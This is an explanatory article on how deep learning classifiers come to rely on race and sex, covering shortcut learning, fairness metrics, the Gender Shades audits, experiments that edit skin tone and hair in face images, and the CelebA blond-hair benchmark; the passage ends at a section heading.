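# Racial and Gender Bias in Deep Learning Classifiers: How Networks Come to Rely on Race and Sex, and How That Reliance Is Detected

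## How a classifier comes to depend on race or gender

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of labels. For example, it might label a photograph "blond" or "not blond", a comment "toxic" or "acceptable", or a chest X-ray "pneumonia" or "clear". Most classifiers for images and text are now deep neural networks, which pass the input through many layers of simple arithmetic. A training procedure uses examples to set the numbers that govern this arithmetic, called weights, so no programmer writes them. Racial or gender bias in a classifier can mean that its answers depend on a person's race or sex, or that it makes more mistakes about one group than about another. Either fault can occur without the other.

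A feature is any property of the input that might be relevant to the answer, such as the colour of the pixels around a face, a word in a CV or the postcode on a loan application. The layers of a deep network compute features from raw pixels or words, so nobody lists them by hand. The last layer combines them into a score, usually a number between 0 and 1 that is treated as the estimated probability of the label, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. With a threshold of 0.5, a photograph that scores 0.7 gets the label "blond" and one that scores 0.4 does not.

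Training starts from random weights. The program scores a batch of examples whose labels are known, a formula called the loss measures how far the scores are from the labels, and an algorithm called gradient descent shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. These steps repeat many thousands of times. The loss is an average over all the examples and contains no term for groups of people. An error on a blond man raises the loss as much as the same error on a blond woman, but the training data may include far fewer blond men.

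### Error rates and flips

Overall accuracy hides that kind of imbalance, so researchers usually look at two other rates. The true positive rate is the share of people with the label who get it (blond people whom the program calls blond). The false positive rate is the share of people without the label who get it anyway. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed computing both separately for each group, and called it equalised odds when they match. Write Y for the true label, Ŷ for the classifier's answer and A for the protected attribute, meaning a characteristic such as race or sex on which law or ethics restricts decisions. The condition is then

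P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for both y = 1 and y = 0.

The condition requires the groups to have equal true positive rates (y = 1) and equal false positive rates (y = 0). The equalised-odds gap measures how far a classifier is from meeting this condition, but papers compute it differently. Du, Tang and colleagues, in *Towards Debiasing DNN Models from Spurious Feature Influence*, add the differences between groups in the two rates, keeping their signs. An excess of false positives in one group can then cancel a shortage of true positives in the same group, so looking at the two differences separately is safer.

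Unlike equalised odds, which compares different people, the counterfactual flip rate measures how often a classifier's answer changes when a person's attribute is edited and everything else stays the same. Most image classifiers return the same answer for the same photograph every time, so a flip can only come from the edit. Flips are harder to interpret in systems that sample their output, because the answer can change without any edit. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) re-ran unchanged patient descriptions through a clinical agent built on a language model, and its action differed in 8.7% of the paired runs. They also showed that such noise can easily hide a real effect, because a shift of ten percentage points in the probability of an action raises the expected flip rate by only one point.

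A flip rate also doesn't show whether decisions flipped to favourable or unfavourable. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) reports flips in 8.0% of decisions on Adult, a standard set of US census records for predicting income. Only 0.90% of decisions were unfavourable because of the person's protected attributes.

### A thousand photographs

Suppose 1,000 training photographs show 480 blond women, 20 blond men, 100 non-blond women and 400 non-blond men. One part of the network detects hair colour with 90% accuracy in every group, and another part detects sex without error. A rule that uses only the hair-colour output correctly classifies 432 of the blond women, 18 of the blond men, 90 of the non-blond women and 360 of the non-blond men, for a total of 900 photographs.

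Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability from evidence, does better on average. The calculation starts with the odds that a person is blond before looking at the hair. A "blond" reading occurs for 90% of blond people and 10% of the others, so it multiplies those odds by 90/10 = 9, while a "not blond" reading divides them by 9. Sex affects the result because the starting odds differ greatly between the women and the men in this collection.

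| Sex | Starting odds of blond | Hair reading | Odds after the reading | Score | Answer at threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 480 : 100 = 4.8 | blond | 4.8 × 9 = 43.2 | 0.98 | blond |
| Woman | 480 : 100 = 4.8 | not blond | 4.8 ÷ 9 = 0.53 | 0.35 | not blond |
| Man | 20 : 400 = 0.05 | blond | 0.05 × 9 = 0.45 | 0.31 | not blond |
| Man | 20 : 400 = 0.05 | not blond | 0.05 ÷ 9 = 0.006 | 0.01 | not blond |

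The classifier still answers by hair color for women, but it answers "not blond" for every man, whatever his hair looks like. This makes it more accurate because the detector reads 58 men as blond when only 18 of them are. Answering "not blond" for all 58 gets those 18 wrong but the other 40 right.

| Group | Photographs | Right, using hair alone | Right, using hair and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond women | 480 | 90% | 90% |
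| Blond men | 20 | 90% | 0% |
| Non-blond women | 100 | 90% | 90% |
| Non-blond men | 400 | 90% | 100% |
| All | 1,000 | 90% | 92.2% |

The true positive rate is now 90% for women and 0% for men, and the false positive rate is 10% for women and 0% for men. The flip rate has risen from zero to 50%, because all 500 photographs with a "blond" reading would get the opposite answer if the sex were switched. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would correctly label the blond men with a "blond" reading, but it would also label every woman blond, including the 100 who are not.

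With 250 photographs in each group, the starting odds that a person is blond are 1 for both sexes. A "blond" reading raises them to 9 for women and men alike, so knowing the person's sex adds nothing and the hair-only rule is the best available. A rule that ignored men's hair would score 70% on this collection. The hair-only rule can also be best when the groups are unequal. With 45 blond men instead of 20, or with a detector that was right more than about 95.2% of the time, a "blond" reading would again be enough to classify a man as blond. Whether the classifier comes to rely on sex therefore depends on how hard the hair is to read as well as on who is in the photographs.

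A network over-weights a feature when it gives the feature more weight than would be justified if the feature were unrelated to the label. In the balanced collection, sex is unrelated to hair colour and should have no weight. In the original collection, sex changes the odds in the Bayes calculation by a factor of 96 (4.8 against 0.05), while the hair reading changes them by a factor of 81. This weighting is statistically sound, because no rule based on those two readings has a higher average accuracy for photographs drawn in the same proportions.

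*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) uses a stricter measure, which is a network's reliance on a feature minus the reliance of the best possible classifier for the same data. The rule in the table scores zero, but real networks often score higher.

### Why networks do this

The most obvious cause is correlation in the data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls a decision rule a shortcut if it does well on data resembling the training set but fails when conditions change. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network easily classified new pictures of the same kind but did no better than chance once the shapes moved, because it had relied on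 position. They also describe a pneumonia detector that worked at the hospitals it was trained on but did poorly elsewhere. It had learned to use marks such as a hospital's metal token on the scan, and some hospitals had more pneumonia than others. Testing on a randomly held-back portion of the data, the usual check, cannot expose such a rule because that portion contains the same correlation, so the hair-and-sex rule would score about 92.2% there too.

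Deleting the protected attribute from the input usually fails because of proxies, which are permitted features that carry information about the attribute. Du and colleagues give ZIP codes and surnames as examples for race. Suppose the network in the example is not given sex but can use a mixture of jaw, clothing and make-up that matches sex in 98% of photographs and has no other connection with hair. The best rule then scores 91.3% and correctly classifies 1.8% of the blond men, almost the same result as when the network had sex as an input. *Counterfactual Fair Opportunity* (2023) reports that, on real records, models trained without race and gender discriminated no less than models trained with them, by three measures of group difference.

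Unequal group sizes cause a separate problem during training. Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, split the loss into a majority part and a minority part. When the minority is small, its part barely affects the direction of gradient descent, and training tends to move first toward what they call a stereotypical predictor, which fits only the majority. On the Adult records, they treated high-income women, 3% of the training set, as the minority. Accuracy on these women took 416% more training to reach 90% than overall accuracy did, so stopping when overall accuracy looks good would be too early for them. In a similar experiment on images, minority accuracy caught up faster in larger networks. Most of these accuracies were measured on the training data, though, and a large network can also reach high training accuracy by memorising individual cases.

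Imbalance may not always hurt. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) proposes that once a shortcut brings the loss on majority examples close to zero, those examples stop influencing the weights, and the few that contradict the shortcut can then dominate the rest of training. The effect seems to need a capable network.

Networks also tend to rely on features that are easy to extract. Hermann and colleagues separate a feature's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it from the input. They built artificial datasets with a core feature that indicated the label 90% of the time and a less reliable shortcut feature, then amplified the shortcut's signal in the input. With enough amplification, networks relied more on the shortcut than on the core feature. Linear models showed little of this bias, but adding a single layer of nonlinear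 units was enough to produce it, and more layers made it worse. In images, making an object larger had the same effect as amplifying a signal. Cues to sex are spread over much of a portrait, so sex is probably a highly available feature in photographs of people, though this is an inference from their result and they did not measure it. Networks also learn easy features earlier. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) found that the part of a network's output due to spurious features settled much faster than the part due to the features that mattered.

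Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, showed that gradient descent also gives too much weight to features that predict the label only slightly when training data is scarce, even if both labels are equally common. If many such features point the same way, the errors add up and the model overpredicts one label. They developed this account partly to explain why models exaggerate the patterns in their data. In one set of pictures, for example, women were twice as likely as men to be the person cooking, but five times as likely in the model's predictions.

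More data can remove some of this reliance. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels, in which a complicated rule is favoured only if its better predictions justify the extra length. They trained networks to say whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5, and tinted the digits in colours that partly matched the answer. With few examples the networks relied on colour, and with more they switched to shape. When the images also carried a watermark that was hard to learn but highly predictive, networks given still more data switched from shape to the watermark. The dataset sizes at which these switches happened had a correlation of 0.976 with the theory's predictions. Extra data therefore removes reliance on a feature only when a better one can replace it. A million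 photographs in the same proportions as the example would leave the odds table unchanged.

Labels can also be biased. Geirhos and colleagues cite a hiring tool that Amazon trained on past human decisions. Gender predicted those decisions so well that removing applicants' names did not help, since the names of all-women colleges still revealed it. A better hair detector would have classified the blond men correctly, but a more accurate hiring tool is no improvement, because the decisions it predicts already depended on sex. Equalised odds does not detect this bias, since a classifier that reproduces every past decision has a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0% in both groups. Hardt and colleagues count it as a merit of their criterion that it always permits a perfect predictor, but this is a merit only if the labels are right.

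### Encoding, reliance and disparity

A network encodes a feature if someone can read that feature from its internal representation, the numbers its layers compute before producing a score. It relies on a feature if its output changes when that feature changes and everything else stays fixed. A disparity is a difference between groups in error rates or outcomes, whatever its cause.

Networks often encode race or gender without relying on it. For example, the inner layers of a spectacles detector built on a general-purpose face network may distinguish men from women well, while the last layer gives that information no weight. If men and women also wear spectacles equally often and the detector works equally well on both, its results will show no disparity. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) showed in controlled tests on language that a small classifier trained on a network's representation,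 called a probe, could extract a property with high accuracy even though the task did not need it. A more direct test of reliance is to delete the property from the representation and see whether the network's behaviour changes. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) recounts that Elazar and colleagues did this in 2021 and found that a probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with how much the task depended on that property.

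Encoding can be unavoidable. The hair-only rule never uses sex, but sex can often be guessed from its hair readings. Guessing "woman" for every "blond" reading and "man" for every other gets 804 of the 1,000 guesses right, compared with 580 for always guessing "woman". More generally, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* that if a condition is more common in one group, any representation that is good at detecting the condition will also carry information about the group.

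A classifier can have different error rates for different groups without relying on race or sex, if it detects a feature less accurately in some people. Suppose the hair detector is right 90% of the time for women and 75% for men, perhaps because short hair fills fewer pixels. Changing a person's sex while keeping the hair pixels the same would not change any answer, but the error rates would still differ. Error rates can also differ when the model barely encodes the group. On a tabular benchmark called Dutch, Parikh and colleagues forced a model's representation to look the same for both groups. This reduced a probe's success at predicting the group from 0.77 to 0.52, where 0.5 is chance, but the equalised-odds gap, which measures the difference in error rates between groups, rose from 0.05 to 0.31.

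The correction that Hardt and colleagues recommend relies on race or gender but leaves no disparity in error rates. It applies a different threshold to each group's scores from a finished classifier, with some randomness where necessary, so that true and false positive rates match across groups. Two people with the same score can therefore get different decisions because of their group. This reliance is deliberate and occurs outside the network, which need not encode race or gender at all.

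Hardt and colleagues also proved a limit on their own method. They constructed two situations with different causal structures, which most people would judge differently, but in which the true labels, the classifier's answers and the protected attribute have the same joint distribution. Comparing error rates therefore cannot distinguish the two, however large the sample. To find out whether a classifier uses race or sex, someone has to change the input or look inside the model.

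## Gender recognition from faces: is skin colour the cause of the errors?

A gender classifier labels a photographed face "female" or "male". In 2018 an audit of three commercial systems found that most of their mistakes were on women with dark skin. Skin colour is an obvious possible cause, but the dark-skinned and light-skinned women in a set of photographs may also differ in hair, make-up, age and facial structure, and error rates alone cannot show which of these differences causes the mistakes. Several teams have since looked for the cause by changing one feature of a face at a time.

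### The Gender Shades audit

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested gender classifiers sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ in April and May 2017. Existing test collections consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, who made up 79.6% of IJB-A, a US government benchmark, and 86.2% of Adience. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist placed each face on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale of skin types. Types I to III counted as lighter and IV to VI as darker. The gender labels came from names, titles and appearance, so "female" meant a person whom others perceive as a woman.

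They then computed error rates for each combination of gender and skin type, which researchers call an intersectional analysis.

| System | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Looking at one attribute at a time would have hidden much of this. Face++ was wrong about 21.3% of women and 16.5% of darker-skinned people, which sounds like two moderate problems, yet it made almost no mistakes about darker men. Darker women made up 21.3% of the benchmark and between 61.0% and 72.4% of the errors, depending on the system. (The paper defines its error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which would be the share of "female" answers that were wrong. The numbers only add up if they are the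 share of each group that the system got wrong.)

Poor photographs could have produced the same pattern, since the European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the comparison on the 437 South African portraits, which were of good quality and included both lighter and darker people. Microsoft's system misclassified 23.8% of the darker women in this group and no one else. That makes image quality an unlikely explanation, but other traits that might go with darker skin could still have caused the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru wrote that skin might not be fully responsible, and that it might be correlated with facial geometry or norms of gender display that were rare in the training data.

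### After the audit

All three vendors soon released new versions. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and reported in *Actionable Auditing* (2019) that the error rate for darker women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, depending on the vendor. The gap in error rates between the best and worst groups shrank from 20.8 points to 1.5 for Microsoft and from 33.7 to 3.6 for Face++, but was still 16.7 for IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker women. IBM had published an error rate of 3.46% for its new version on darker women, lower than the repeat audit's 16.97% because IBM counted only answers given with more than 99% confidence.

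By October 2019 Amazon had caught up. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested three vendors on photographs of 80 celebrities, 20 from each of the four groups. The gap in gender accuracy between the best and worst group was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft and 0.50 for Amazon, against 19.1 for Clarifai, which no earlier audit had covered. But when guessing age, both Microsoft and Amazon were about 29 points less accurate on darker-skinned women than on their best group. Raji and colleagues suggest that companies may fix only what auditors publicly measure. They also doubt that improving gender recognition is always worthwhile, because it excludes transgender and non-binary people even when it works as designed.

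The updates show that vendors could close most of the gap within months, but they show much less about what caused it. The companies cited more diverse training data, though outsiders could not see what had changed in the data or the training.

### Lightening and darkening real faces

Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018), a team mostly from IBM, examined the company's own classifier in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*. They assembled a close copy of the parliamentarians benchmark with 1,204 portraits. The August 2018 version of IBM's system correctly identified the gender of 82.5% of the dark-skinned women, 98.5% of the light-skinned women, 99.3% of the dark-skinned men and 99.5% of the light-skinned men.

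To test whether the system relied on skin tone, the researchers needed to change the tone and leave the rest of the face alone. They converted each photograph to YCrCb, a format that stores one number for a pixel's brightness, or luminance (Y), and two for its colour (Cr and Cb). The colour numbers of skin were nearly the same in all the portraits. Light and dark skin differed almost entirely in brightness, so they could alter skin type by changing one number per pixel.

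Their simpler method is a luminance shift. A program picks out the skin pixels by their colour values and finds their most common brightness. It subtracts this from the target brightness and adds the difference to the brightness values in the picture. If the most common value is 80 and the target is 150, the program adds 70, so a pixel at 100 goes to 170. A pixel at 200 goes only to 255, the top of the scale. The results often looked unnatural. A slower method, optimal transport, gave more realistic faces. It adjusts the whole distribution of skin brightness to match a target distribution while changing the picture as little as possible.

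Neither edit changed many answers. IBM's system returns a score between 0 and 1 for "male", with a threshold of 0.5. When the luminance shift was used to lighten the skin of the 212 dark-skinned women, 86.6% of their scores stayed within 0.1 of the original, and 5 wrong answers became right. With optimal transport, 76.6% of the scores stayed within 0.1, and 9 wrong answers became right. Darkening the skin of the 296 light-skinned women produced no new errors with the luminance shift and two with optimal transport.

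Muthukumar and colleagues concluded that skin type by itself has a minimal effect. That seems right for the group as a whole, but the system had already classified most of the 212 women correctly, so lightening their skin could correct only the remaining errors. There were 33 to 37 of these (the paper's figures differ slightly), and lightening corrected about one in seven by one method and one in four by the other, more realistic one. Some of these corrections may be noise, since any alteration to a photograph can change the classification when the score is already near the threshold. Still, the result fits a minor role for skin tone better than none at all, and most of the gap needs another explanation.

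### Short hair and cropped faces

The team next tested whether hair length explained the errors, because 29 of the 33 misclassified dark-skinned women they counted had short hair. They labelled every woman in the collection by hair length and compared the accuracies.

| | Accuracy, short hair | Accuracy, long hair | Share with short hair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark-skinned women | 75% | 92% | 72% |
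| Light-skinned women | 90% | 99.5% | 46% |

IBM's system was clearly less accurate on women with short hair, and more of the dark-skinned women had short hair. We can use the table to estimate how much of the gap this explains. Dark-skinned women, 72% of whom had short hair, have an average accuracy of 0.72 × 75% + 0.28 × 92%, or about 80%. If only 46% had short hair, as among light-skinned women, their average would be about 84%. The average for light-skinned women is 95%, so the difference in hair length accounts for roughly 4 of the 15 points. This estimate is rough, because the averages are about three points below the accuracies that the paper gives for each group. Hair length also cannot explain the gap between dark-skinned and light-skinned women within each hair-length group, which is 15 points for short hair and 7.5 for long hair.

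Muthukumar and colleagues then removed the hair by cropping the portraits to the face. IBM's service did not allow this kind of control, so they trained new classifiers on numerical descriptions of the cropped faces, taken from existing face networks. With features from IBM's network, accuracy was 66.3% for dark-skinned women and 80.6% for light-skinned women. With features from a newer network, it was 82.5% and 97.6%, or 75.4% and 95.5% with a different setting. The gap between the two groups of women was between 14 and 20 points without hair, compared with 16 points for IBM's full system. The test shows that a large gap can arise without hair, but it does not prove that IBM's system made no use of hair, because the classifiers were different.

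The team then examined the remaining possible cause, the face itself. They trained one more network and searched for the smallest part of each image that was enough to produce the original answer. For women this was mostly the lips, eyes and cheeks, and for men the nose and forehead. They suspect that the network learned to associate women with lipstick and other make-up because its training photographs showed celebrities, and that differences in lip and cheek structure between women of European and African descent add to the problem. The evidence for this is weaker than for the earlier steps, because it comes from a network that classified only 70.5% of dark-skinned women correctly, and because nobody edited the lips or the make-up to see whether the answers changed.

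Krishnan, Almadan and Rattani (2020), in *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups*, give some support to the idea that facial structure matters. They tuned five networks on FairFace, a collection of photographs in which most of the seven racial groups appear in similar numbers. Most of the networks were about 91% accurate overall, but all five did worst on Black women, averaging 74.9%. The researchers measured 68 points on each face and, from the results, suggested bone structure as a cause. This evidence is also correlational, but the experiment weakens one popular explanation, that Black women were too rare in the training data.

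### Synthetic transects

Cropping can remove hair but cannot lengthen it. Muthukumar and colleagues had decided against editing hair with an image generator because the generators of the time were trained on biased collections of celebrity photos and could not change one attribute without altering others. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) used a generator anyway in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, and had people check the images it produced.

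Bias can be measured by observation or by experiment. An observational measurement, such as the audit of parliamentarians' portraits, compares error rates between groups on unaltered photographs. An experimental measurement changes one attribute and holds the others fixed. This helps separate effects that the portraits can confuse, since hair length and skin colour are correlated in them and an effect of hair can look like an effect of skin.

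The team generated faces with StyleGAN2, a network that turns a list of numbers, called a latent vector, into a picture of a person who doesn't exist. Similar vectors give similar faces, so moving through the space of vectors changes a face gradually. The team generated 5,000 random faces and paid people to rate each one for gender, skin colour, hair length, age and other attributes. For each attribute, they fitted a simple linear model that predicts the rating from the vector. Each model gives the direction in which the attribute increases fastest and the boundary where it is neutral.

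Moving straight along one of these directions can change other attributes as well. Shorter hair, for instance, also made faces look more masculine. To reduce this, the team adjusted each direction until it was at right angles to those of all the other attributes. A step along the adjusted hair direction then leaves the predicted gender where it was. To make a set of matched faces, they took a random vector, moved it to the point z₀ where skin colour, hair length and gender were all neutral, and generated

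face = G(z₀ + s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + s₃v₃),

where G is the generator, v₁, v₂ and v₃ are the three adjusted directions, and each s takes one of two values. This gives eight versions of a face, with every combination of light or dark skin, short or medium-length hair, and male or female appearance. They call such a grid a transect, and they made 1,000 of them.

People then rated all 8,000 faces, with five ratings for each attribute, which served as the ground truth. If the generator was meant to produce a woman's face but most raters saw a man, the face counted as male. The team discarded faces that looked fake or ambiguous, and then those of children and teenagers, which left 5,335.

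They tested two classifiers with the same architecture, one trained on a large celebrity collection called CelebA and the other on FairFace. Both had done worst on dark-skinned women in a copy of the parliamentarians benchmark, like the commercial systems before them. For each classifier the team fitted a logistic regression that predicts its mistakes on the synthetic faces:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β₁₇x₁₇.

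Here p is the probability of an error, and each x is 1 if the face has a certain characteristic, such as dark skin or a beard, and 0 if not. Each coefficient β is the change in the log odds of an error when its characteristic is present and the others stay the same, so a β of 0.69 would double the odds.

The coefficients for skin colour were negligible, while those for gender, hair length, facial hair, make-up and age were clearly not. The networks misclassified women with short hair more often than women with longer hair, whatever their skin colour. The same two networks thus appeared to do worse on dark-skinned women in the portraits but not on dark skin in the transects. Balakrishnan and colleagues attribute this difference to the link between skin colour and hair in the portraits. They therefore recommend adding short-haired women and long-haired men of all races to the training data,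 rather than more dark-skinned women.

### Does hair matter or not?

The two studies agree that changing skin colour has little effect, but they seem to disagree about hair length. The IBM team wrote that it was not the cause of the errors, whereas the transect study found it to be among the main causes.

Both can be right, because they tested different things. Cropping shows that the gap between dark-skinned and light-skinned women remains when classifiers are given only the face. The transects show that hair affects a model's errors when it is visible. IBM's own system had the same weakness, with 75% accuracy on dark-skinned women with short hair and 92% on those with long hair. A network can use hair when it is visible and lips and cheeks when it is not, and both kinds of cue can work less well for dark-skinned women.

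Estimates differ on how much of the gap in the portraits is due to hair. Balakrishnan and colleagues think hair is probably the main reason the two methods diverge. The hair-length table suggests it accounts for about a quarter of the gap, and the cropping test also points to another source for most of it. The estimates may differ partly because the teams labelled hair length differently. The IBM team recorded short hair on 46% of light-skinned women, while Balakrishnan's team wrote that almost no light-skinned women in the same kind of portraits had it. Such a strict standard for short hair would make hair and skin colour look much more closely linked.

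The transects also could not test the IBM team's preferred explanation. All eight faces in a grid were meant to share one facial structure, and the regression had no variable for the shape of lips or cheekbones. Finding no effect of skin colour is therefore compatible with a large effect of facial features more common among women of African descent. Darkening a face does not change its race, and on some philosophical accounts no edit could change it.

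The generator often added a beard when it lengthened a man's hair, which probably explains why long hair did not make men harder to classify. It also tended to add earrings when it made a dark-skinned face look female. Nobody had rated the faces for earrings, so the regression could not correct for them, and they may have made dark-skinned women artificially easy to recognise, which would hide an effect of skin colour. The team also chose research models over commercial ones so that others could repeat the work, which leaves open whether commercial models behave the same way. Both teams worked for companies whose products the audits had criticised, though each described its method in enough detail for outsiders to check it.

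Some tests with synthetic faces do find racial differences. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) applied a similar method to software that decides whether two photographs show the same person, the technology behind police face searches. Using 48,000 pairs of synthetic faces and 555,000 human ratings, it found that three research models were less accurate on Black and East Asian faces. Hair also affects accuracy in this task. In *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem*, Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues (2022) found that the lower accuracy for women largely disappeared once they balanced the photographs for how much the hairstyle covered the face.

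### A small effect in commercial systems

A larger test on commercial products found that skin tone does have an effect. *Beyond Skin Tone* (2023) used a later generator, StyleGAN3, to lighten and darken 30,000 celebrity portraits, and tested them on products from Amazon, Microsoft and Clarifai and on a public model trained on FairFace. Passing a photograph through the generator can alter the background or the gaze even without an edit, so the researchers compared each edited face with a regenerated version of the original, which is the baseline in this table of accuracies.

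| System | Women, baseline | Women, lighter | Women, darker | Men, baseline | Men, lighter | Men, darker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 99.7% | 99.8% | 98.8% | 94.8% | 90.7% | 97.7% |
| Microsoft | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.1% | 95.8% | 92.6% | 97.7% |
| Clarifai | 95.3% | 96.0% | 93.0% | 85.9% | 80.1% | 92.2% |
| FairFace model | 99.5% | 99.8% | 98.2% | 92.9% | 87.6% | 96.6% |

All four systems were more likely to label a face "female" when its skin was lighter and "male" when it was darker. Darkening the skin lowered accuracy on women by 0.7 to 2.3 percentage points and raised it on men by 1.9 to 6.3. Although the losses for women were small in percentage points, Amazon's error rate on women more than tripled, from 0.33% to 1.16%, and Microsoft's roughly quadrupled, from 0.22% to 0.89%. These systems therefore rely on skin tone as a weak cue to gender.

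This finding can be reconciled with the transect results. If darker skin causes more errors on women and fewer on men, a regression with a single skin-colour coefficient for both will partly average the effect away. Balakrishnan and colleagues also compared skin tones within each gender and saw no consistent pattern, but they had fewer than 700 faces on average for each of the eight combinations, so a difference of one or two percentage points would be hard to tell from chance. The effect is also in the right direction to contribute to the errors on dark-skinned women in *Gender Shades*, but it is much too small to account for error rates of 20% to 35% unless the 2017 systems were far more sensitive to skin tone than these.

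### Newer image editors

Generators of the StyleGAN family are persistently weak in this kind of test because they change other features along with the intended one. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) shows that StyleGAN2 adds heavy make-up and a bigger smile when used to make a face more feminine, and wrinkles when used to make it more masculine. A classifier that changes its answer after such an edit may be responding to the smile, for example, rather than to the intended change in gender.

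Diffusion models, which build a picture by removing noise in many small steps, can edit a real photograph from a written instruction. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) used one to change the apparent sex of people in two well-known face collections. Some edits failed, so five people judged each pair of pictures to filter out the failures, which left 1,352 pairs. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) describes a more ambitious edit. The instruction is to change skin tone and subtle facial features so that viewers will see the person as a member of one of ten race and gender groups, while keeping the scene, pose and clothing fixed. This edit covers some of the facial structure that colour edits and transects left unchanged. A woman's face on a man's body might confuse the model being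 tested, so the researchers also ran the analysis on only the pictures where the new gender matched the original body, and the gender effects remained.

The editing models are also biased. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026) found that most of them made the requested edits about equally well across groups, but made more unrequested changes to men's faces, especially those of dark-skinned men. A bias test that uses such edits could therefore show too many changed answers for dark-skinned men even if the classifier treated everyone alike. Having people rate every edited face, as in the transects, is still the best protection against this error. These four works test smile detection, social stereotypes and the editing models themselves, so the evidence on why gender classifiers fail on dark-skinned women still comes mainly from the older experiments.

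### How current systems perform

General-purpose models that accept images can now identify gender without special training. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (Elobaid, 2026) tested four such models from 2025 on stills from a large video collection and found accuracies of 95.4% to 98.8%. Three of the four did better on men. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was right about 99.2% of men and 94.2% of women, a difference of six mistakes with 120 pictures per group. On another collection, three of the models scored between 94.4% and 97.5%, but Microsoft's Phi-4 Multimodal scored 48.8%. Elobaid does not report gender accuracy separately for dark-skinned women, so it is unclear from these results whether the gap that *Gender Shades* found has closed.

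A newer version of the cropping test suggests that many current models depend little on what surrounds the face. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models on FairFace photographs with a tight crop and again with a wider margin. The gender accuracy of conventional models, which produce their answers one word at a time, changed by less than 4%.

A classifier that does well on ordinary photographs may not do well on every kind of face. In *My Kind of Woman* (2024), Amazon's system scored 100% on synthetic women generated to look attractive and 88.96% on those generated to look unattractive. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (Doh, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) tested three widely used open classifiers on 26,400 faces from two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, cropped to exclude clothing and background. All three made more mistakes on women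 than on men, particularly on women generated from prompts with words such as "unhappy" or "untrustworthy". The test treated the gender given in the prompt as the correct answer. Unlike the transects, it had no human raters to identify cases where the prompt specified a woman but most people would take the generated face for a man's.

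## A hair-colour classifier that relies on sex

A hair-colour classifier, unlike a gender classifier, should not depend on a person's sex. Labelling celebrity photographs "blond" or "not blond" has therefore become a standard test for methods that try to stop a network from relying on a shortcut.

The photographs come from CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity faces from the internet. According to *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022), paid annotators supplied 40 labels, including "Blond Hair" and "Male". Networks learn from the training photographs, and researchers choose settings on the validation photographs and measure the final score on the test photographs. *ExMap* (2024) lists the number of photographs in each group.

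| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond women | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| Non-blond men | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| Blond women | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| Blond men | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |
| All | 162,770 | 19,867 | 19,962 |

In the training set, about 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond. If a network reads hair colour only as "blond" or "not blond", and its reading is right less than 98% of the time, it gets the best average score by labelling every man "not blond". The calculation is the same as for the thousand photographs earlier.

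*Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (2026) points out that the "Male" label records an outsider's judgement, not how people identify themselves. Some hair labels are also doubtful. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) picked out 3,839 training photographs, many of them ambiguous, and a second model's prediction differed from the hair label on 1,679 of them.

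### Ordinary training

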